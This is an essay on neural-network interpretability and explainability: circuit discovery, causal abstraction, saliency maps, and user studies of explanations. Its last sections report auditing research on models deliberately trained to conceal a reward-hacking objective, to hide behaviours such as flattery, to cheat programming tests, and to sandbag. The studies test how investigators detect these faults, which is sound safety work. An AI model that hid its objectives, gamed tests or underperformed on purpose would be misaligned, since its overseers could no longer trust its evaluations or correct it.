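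Another possible reply is that much of a language model's bulk may be stored facts. A telephone directory can have a million entries, but one sentence can explain how to use it. If a model retrieves every capital city in the same way, people could understand the method without a summary of the facts, and explaining one answer would require only the method and the facts used for that answer. This reply fails to the extent that a model has learned a separate trick for each of many situations. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do some of both. When it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it works out that the state is Texas and then finds Austin, but it also uses a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

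### The difficulty of finding a small circuit

A short explanation could exist without anyone being able to find it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to find circuits in ordinary layered networks. It treats a circuit as a set of neurons with a specified property, such as reproducing the network's output by itself.

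The simplest method is to try every set of neurons. A network with 50 neurons has about a quadrillion sets, which would take 36 years to test at a million per second. With 60 neurons, it would take more than 36,000 years. Better algorithms can skip most of the sets, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that many tasks are still intractable, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. They call a task intractable if no algorithm can solve it on every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

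The table gives some of their results. In each case, k is a limit on the number of neurons.

| What the investigator wants | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | Intractable | Intractable, and in a harder class |
| At most k neurons whose deletion changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| At most k neurons that include part of every circuit able to reproduce the output | Intractable | Intractable |
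| Neurons that are active for one list of inputs and inactive for another | Feasible | Unsettled |
| A circuit that reproduces the output, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Feasible | Unsettled |

A circuit that works on all inputs is harder to find, partly because it is harder to check. An investigator can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once. If each input consists of 100 yes-or-no values, checking every possible input could take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. A circuit can therefore pass every test on a dataset and fail on other inputs. In the detector network for boxes and cylinders, for example, the unit for red cylinders is enough to label a red cylinder correctly, but labelling all four objects takes both hidden units. For a red box, an investigator could delete both units and still get the right label, because that label is 0.

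The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. For finding a smallest circuit that reproduces the output, or a smallest set of neurons whose deletion changes it, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, and several kinds of randomized methods.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that every network is hard to analyse. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing search methods often disagree or find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. Intractable problems can also be manageable in practice. Several of the tasks for known inputs can be translated into a standard logic problem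 that existing solvers often handle well. And an investigator may not need the smallest circuit, because one with 15 neurons could be nearly as informative as one with 12.

The last row of the table, the quasi-minimal circuit, is the main relaxation they propose. It may contain neurons it doesn't need, but the investigator knows at least one whose removal would break it. To find such a circuit, the investigator can delete half of the neurons and see whether the output changes. The investigator then restores half of the deleted neurons if it does, or deletes half of the remaining ones if it doesn't. Repeating this narrows the gap between a set that works and a smaller one that doesn't, until they differ by a single neuron. With 65,536 neurons, this takes 16 tests, provided that deleting everything would change the output.

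Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated search method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why its results are interesting but often include unnecessary parts. Such a circuit is useful to a developer who wants to break a behaviour, but someone who wants to know everything the behaviour depends on needs more than one essential neuron.

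### Several correct accounts of one network

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network each step takes place. There can be alternatives to both. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can match the same network.

A slightly larger detector network shows how rival circuits arise. Suppose it has two identical units for red cylinders and two for blue boxes, and gives the label 1 whenever its output is above 0.5. Any circuit with at least one unit of each kind labels all four objects correctly. There are three ways to include one or both units of a kind, so 9 of the 16 possible circuits work, and 4 of those have only two units, the minimum. An investigator who reported one of these four as the network's mechanism would be choosing arbitrarily.

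People who agree on the circuit can still interpret it differently. One investigator might say that the counting network computes "red or box" in its first hidden unit and "red and box" in its second, then gives the label 1 if only the first is true. Another might say that the network counts how many of the two properties an object has and subtracts twice any excess over one.

Suppose this network also gives the label 1 whenever its output is above 0.5. Both accounts then predict the right label after any swap of a hidden activation between two objects. For example, if an investigator replaces the first activation for a red cylinder with the one for a red box, which is 2, the output becomes 2. The label is then 1, as both accounts predict. The investigators could still settle their disagreement by looking at the output, which fits only the counting account, since an answer of "true" should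 come out as 1.

### Translations that do the network's work

Researchers use swaps like these to test whether a network implements an algorithm. Because a variable in the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, they first translate the activations into a new set of numbers, swap one or more of those, and translate back. They then measure how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap. Most studies allow only linear translations, in which each new number is a weighted sum of activations, though the underlying theory, causal abstraction, does not require this.

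Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the mapping between them is unrestricted. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it.

Suppose, for example, that a layer stores only an arbitrary serial number for each object, with 3 for a blue cylinder, 1 for a red cylinder, 4 for a blue box and 2 for a red box. An investigator writes a table that translates 3 into (0, 0), 1 into (1, 0), 4 into (0, 1) and 2 into (1, 1), and calls the two new numbers "red" and "box". Turning "red" on for a blue box changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), which the table translates back into 2, and the later layers treat the object as a red box. Every such swap works, even though the table, not the layer, supplied the division into colour and shape.

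A more complicated translation can also compensate for a network that can't do the task. After a swap, the translation can return whichever activation makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem in language models with random weights. These models can't complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a coat to" with the right name, but with flexible translations they matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of swaps. The smallest trained models in the same family also matched it, although they can't do the task either. In small networks trained to compare pairs of items, earlier researchers had found that the first layer was easier to match to an algorithm for that task than later layers were. That difference disappeared with more powerful translations.

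Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem, but it may miss information that a network stores in another way. In the addition network, for instance, a weighted sum of activations can give the cosine or sine of a number's angle, but not the angle itself. Researchers who allow more complicated translations have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, and this is the dilemma in the paper's title.

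### Choosing between rival explanations

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. Investigators could state this assumption before they test an explanation. They could also fit the same kind of translation to a network with random weights. If the trained and random networks both score 100%, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The complexity of the translation may be more informative. As language models trained for longer, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that more of the computation was happening in the models and less in the translations.

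Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one true way to divide a network into parts. In their view, a division is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If one dictionary of features has a single entry for dogs and another has an entry for each breed, neither has to be wrong.

Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable when the explanations are compatible. For example, all nine circuits in the enlarged detector network follow from the statement that one unit of each kind is enough. A person who knows this understands the network better than someone who knows only one of the circuits, and can predict what will happen if a unit fails. But if two explanations make different predictions about a new case, they can't both be right about it, however useful each has been so far. Further experiments are then necessary, preferably on inputs or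 internal changes that nobody used to develop either explanation.

### Reading a summary written by AI agents

If a good explanation of a whole model must be very long, people could let AI systems do most of the reading. Barez and colleagues describe systems that label features much as the 2023 project labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. One language model writes a label, and another uses it to predict activations on new texts. If the predictions are poor, the system tries again. These systems can label millions of features, and newer ones also explain circuits.

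Someone who reads only the final summary may learn something important, such as that a model refused a request because it misclassified a chemistry exercise as an attempt to make a weapon. She understands that part of the model's behaviour if she can use the summary to predict how the model will respond to a reworded exercise. Otherwise, she is relying on someone else's account. That might be enough to justify a decision, as when a patient trusts a drug trial, but only if someone has checked the account.

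Small error rates matter when an explanation combines many labels. If each label has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an explanation that relies on ten of them has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right. The errors may not be independent, because one model often writes all the labels. Barez and colleagues warn that a single model can repeat the same mistake for every feature, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent. The tools in Cammarata's audit made this kind of mistake when they at first used only the text before each word. Language models may also report mainly positive results or adapt an explanation to what the user seems to want.

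Barez and colleagues propose that experts review a random sample, such as 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. For a million labels, that would be 50,000 reviews, which would take one person about 42 working weeks at two minutes each. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate the average error rate. If one label in ten is wrong, 1,000 reviews will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the true rate.

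Random samples are much worse at finding a few important mistakes. Suppose that 20 of the million labels concern a hidden tendency to deceive, and all 20 are wrong. A sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including any of them, and even a sample of 50,000 has a 36% chance of missing them all. Barez and colleagues suggest that people also examine every feature whose description seems relevant to safety. This would catch a feature wrongly labelled as relevant to safety, but would miss a deception feature that the system had labelled "polite phrases".

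Auditors can look for this weakness with another of the proposed checks, planting features designed to mislead the system. If the system correctly labels 45 out of 50 planted features, auditors have some evidence that it would correctly label 90% of similar ones, although real features may be harder to label. They can also have several models label the same feature and investigate disagreements. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

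A better check is to change the feature inside the network and compare the result with what the label implies. People can decide what counts as success, let software run the experiments on all million features, and then investigate the failures and a random sample of the successes. They also need to repeat the checks after developers retrain the model, because the old labels may no longer be accurate.

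## Do explanations help users and designers?

An explanation can be true and short enough to read but still not help the person who gets it. Researchers can test whether it helps by giving some people an answer with an explanation and others only the answer, then comparing how well the two groups do. Most such tests use explanations that are much simpler than a circuit or a list of labelled neurons. They show which parts of the input, or which earlier cases, an output depended on, and software can produce them for almost any network. Mihály Héder writes in *ERCIM News* that researchers call an explanation local if it covers a single output and similar inputs, and global if it covers the whole model.

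### Pixels and gradients

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to an output, usually by colouring the pixels of a picture. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes.

For a red box with slightly rounded edges, x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.9, and the counting network and the detector network both output 0.1. Making the box a little less red would raise the counting network's output and lower the detector network's, so the gradient for colour is −1 in the first and 1 in the second. The gradients therefore distinguish two networks that give the same answer. But they describe only the effects of small changes, and people often want to know about large ones, such as what would happen if the box were blue.

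Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look noisy, so researchers have developed many variants. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the actual picture, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and discards negative values at each ReLU unit. GradCAM measures gradients at a late layer and highlights whole regions instead of single pixels.

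### Shapley values for a red box

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members, and researchers now use it to divide a network's output among its inputs. The calculation starts with every input at a baseline value and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in output when it switches. This credit can depend on the order of the switches, so an input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

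For a red box, with a blue cylinder (0, 0) as the baseline, there are two orders:

| Order | Credit for colour | Credit for shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, then shape | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Shape, then colour | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0 | ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0 |

According to these values, neither colour nor shape mattered, although together they determine the label and changing either one would reverse it. Integrated gradients gives the same result for the counting network. Along the path from the blue cylinder to the red box, the gradient for colour is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the average is 0.

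The zeros are calculated correctly. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, which here is 0 − 0. But a user will probably read "0" as "irrelevant". If the baseline is a blue box instead, colour gets −1 and shape gets 0. If the calculation averages over all four objects whenever an input isn't yet known, colour and shape get −¼ each. All of these values are correct, but a user who sees only the numbers can't tell which comparison they describe.

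Scoring pairs of inputs would help. Making the object red adds 1 to the baseline's output, and so does making it a box, but doing both adds 0, so the combination accounts for 0 − (1 + 1) = −2. With 100 inputs, however, there are 4,950 pairs, which is more than most people would want to read. Calculating even ordinary Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because 20 inputs have over a million combinations. The popular SHAP software, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, therefore approximates them.

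### Concepts, examples and counterfactuals

People often need explanations in terms of concepts rather than pixels. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors, which let an investigator test how a concept such as stripes affects a network's output. The investigator collects pictures with and without stripes, records a layer's activations for both, and finds a direction that separates the two groups. The gradient along that direction indicates whether more "stripes" would raise the network's score for "zebra". Unlike a concept bottleneck model, the network needs no special design.

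This method can also hide effects that cancel out on average. In the counting network, changing any object's colour reverses its label. The hidden activations average (1.5, 0.5) for red objects and (0.5, 0) for blue ones, so a simple vector for "red" is the difference, (1, 0.5). But moving along this vector changes the output by 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, because colour makes no difference on average: half of the red objects and half of the blue ones get the label 1.

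An explanation can instead show the user similar training examples, or the examples that most influenced the network's weights. Examples usually count as similar if they produce similar activations in the network. In the counting network, a red cylinder and a blue box produce identical hidden activations, so the software might explain the network's response to a red cylinder by showing a blue box, which would be accurate but probably confusing to the user.

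A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different answer. For the red box, "if it were blue, the label would be 1" and "if it were a cylinder, the label would be 1" are true of both networks. Either statement gives a user more information than two zeros do. Real cases have many counterfactuals, and some are useless. An applicant might learn from a lender's software that she would have got the loan if her income were higher or if she were ten years older, but she can act only on the first. For her, the explanation succeeds if she makes the change, applies again and gets the loan. An explanation that was correct when she received it can still fail if the lender has since replaced the model.

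### Maps that ignored the network

A saliency map can look right without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this dependence. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can do no better than guess on new pictures. If a map for a medical scan stays the same when the network has learned random diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

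Gradient and GradCAM maps passed the test because they changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even after every layer had random weights. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained network or training data.

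Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. Its maps still showed a recognisable bird after much of the network had been made random, but whether a pixel counted for or against the answer was no longer related to the original map. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies by the input. In images of handwritten digits on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit stays visible. Someone who judges a map by whether it highlights the right object could easily approve one from a network that has learned nothing.

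Later work qualified these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified, including one that approximates Shapley values, produce different maps when the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the check's result depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single bird, maps from a trained network and a random one might both highlight the bird, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore used pictures with more than one object and trained different networks to identify different objects. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, and the check gave no reason to prefer either.

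Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that a new image classifier's maps changed a great deal when its weights were made random. The check is easy to pass, since a program that turned a network's weights into random speckles would also pass it. For most photographs, nobody knows what the correct map would look like, so a stricter test has to measure whether the maps help people do a task.

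### Apartment prices

The kind of explanation people need depends on who they are. Héder describes a draft standard that distinguishes users, bystanders whom a system may affect, and experts such as auditors and accident investigators. A music listener may need only "other users who listened to this also liked the following", while mathematical explanations are for the experts.

An explanation helps a user who has to accept or reject advice if it leads to better decisions than the advice alone, with the user accepting more of the good advice, rejecting more of the bad, or both. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors, because confidence and trust are poor substitutes. Such measurements seem to be rare. The reference list of *Raising the Stakes* (2025) includes a paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable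 AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is one of the most careful studies, with 3,800 participants across four experiments and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplies each of a few quantities by a fixed number and adds the results. Each participant's model used either two quantities (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either showed its multipliers or was a black box. For ordinary apartments, all participants got the same predictions, so only the presentation could make a difference.

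In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the transparent two-quantity model were best at guessing what it would predict. They understood it better in that sense, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-quantity black box followed theirs. They could have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

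The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom without accounting for how odd that combination is, so its price was much too high. People who saw the model's workings corrected the price less than people who didn't, even though seeing the multiplier gave them what they needed to spot the mistake. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average.

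The likely cause is information overload. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those with a transparent model became better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants on screen that the apartment was unusual, and among them the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared. Learning that the case was strange apparently helped people more than learning how the model worked.

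These results seem to count against Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with readable models, because this model was already about as readable as a model can be. She could fairly reply that the participants were laypeople with a few minutes' practice. An analyst who studied the same multipliers for an afternoon might notice that the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and fix it. Users would then benefit from the designer's ability to read the model, even if they never read it themselves.

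### Advice with reasons attached

Many earlier studies reported that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI system was much better at the task than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow the system would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the system's advice.

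Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which people and the system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, an expert wrote a short argument for the suggested answer. The comparison group saw the system's suggestion and its confidence, but no explanation.

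On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's suggestions with confidence scores were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the system alone. When they also saw explanations of the suggestions, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the reviews, explanations by an expert did no better than automatic ones.

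On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped a little when the system was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes there on their own. Highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the system was unsure made people less inclined to follow the system blindly, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy.

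People still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% rated the system's help as useful when it included these adaptive expert explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only the system's confidence. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would conclude that they worked.

### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which might suit users better than highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on 320 people. Each participant made 20 decisions about either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions,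 and the rest also saw explanations that were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

The explanations had no significant effect on people's accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when given a neutral explanation, but an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same. For example, if a system is right 70% of the time, following its correct advice 3 percentage points more often and its incorrect advice 7 points more often leaves accuracy unchanged, because 0.7 × 3 equals 0.3 × 7.

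With 80 people per type of explanation, the study could easily have missed a benefit of two or three percentage points. GPT-4o is also an old model, though Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and don't expect the results to differ much. More fundamentally, nobody checked whether the explanations described how GPT-4o reached its predictions. The experiment tested plausible reasons, which are what most chatbot users get, and its results may not apply to explanations that researchers have verified by examining a model's internal operations.

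Other studies have found similar results. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis that found explanations based on rules or input features often don't improve decisions any more than the prediction alone does. In a 2025 study they describe, turning SHAP values into a story greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but didn't change how often they agreed with the model. In another 2025 study, deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

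Explanations do help in some cases. A 2024 experiment at a public art festival found that they improved people's decisions about which mushrooms to pick. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge tutoring, cites evidence that causal explanations help people recognise when an AI system is wrong, and that people with less expertise are more likely to rely on a system too much. An explanation probably helps most when users can check it against something they know or can see, such as the colour of a mushroom's gills, because otherwise they can judge it only by how fluent it is.

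### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Designers have more time than users and can look inside a network, so explanations may help them more. But Bansal and colleagues mention research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting their models too much, so explanations need to be tested on designers too. One obvious test is to hide a fault in a model and see who finds it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that objective. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers with long lists, for example, a model with this objective would write long lists whether or not they helped. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The successful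 teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and their tools included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages. Anthropic reports that methods from this exercise later informed its audits of production models.

The game showed that investigators can find a hidden objective, but it's weak evidence about which tool to use. The successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so the fourth team's failure doesn't show that the internal tools were necessary. Four teams are also too few to compare several tools, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

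*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) proposed judging a tool by whether, over many attempts, an AI agent finds more with it than without it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The models had also learned not to admit to the behaviour. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

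The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, which the target model then continued outside its usual chat format. Two similar tools, which made the target write the user's side of a conversation or continue a reply someone else had begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

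Tools that use the model's activations helped the agent with only some of the models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour came from training on documents that described it and the training against confessing was weaker. They made almost no difference when the behaviour came from example conversations, and they made the agent slightly worse when the training against confessing was stronger. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens were of little use overall. A method that pushes the model's activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. With this method, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

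A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But with the best tools that didn't look inside the model, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

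The internal tools sometimes supplied good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have discovered the cheating, so these figures partly measure Claude Haiku 4.5's ability. Better tools might also help more. For instance, Shone and Dunlap's labelled neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in a separate test.

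The competition also favoured tools that work through prompts, because every hidden behaviour showed up in some of the model's answers. Internal tools should have their greatest advantage when a behaviour is so rare or well concealed that no reasonable number of prompts would trigger it. On the other hand, researchers had added the competition's hidden behaviours through brief, narrow training, which tends to leave easily read traces. Faults that arise on their own may be harder to find by any method.

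### Finding a fault and repairing it

Finding a fault and repairing it may require different tools, and a repair can work even if no one has found the fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners to study sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but found no reliable method. Training a model further on the kind of task in question was effective at eliminating sandbagging, but the institute reports that this training was less effective at detecting it. One reason may be that any model can improve with practice, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was hiding an ability before.

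This repair needs examples of excellent performance, which are hard to produce for open-ended tasks, and outside testers often cannot train the model they are testing. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) helped find sandbagging but were easily confused.

Descriptions of activations helped researchers trace Claude Opus 4.6's stray replies in Russian to faulty training examples. The natural remedy is to correct those examples, which requires no further knowledge of how the network works internally. In the detector network, by contrast, knowing which unit detects blue boxes is enough to change their label.

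Success therefore means different things for finding faults and for repairing them. A tool for finding faults succeeds if it reveals more of them than good prompting does for the same effort, without too many false alarms. It must do this on models its developers did not use to refine it. Knowledge of a mechanism helps with repair if the resulting change stops the fault on new inputs, leaves other abilities intact, and does so better or with fewer resources than retraining on corrected examples. AuditBench ends when the investigator has guessed the behaviour, so its results don't show which of these tools would help designers remove it.
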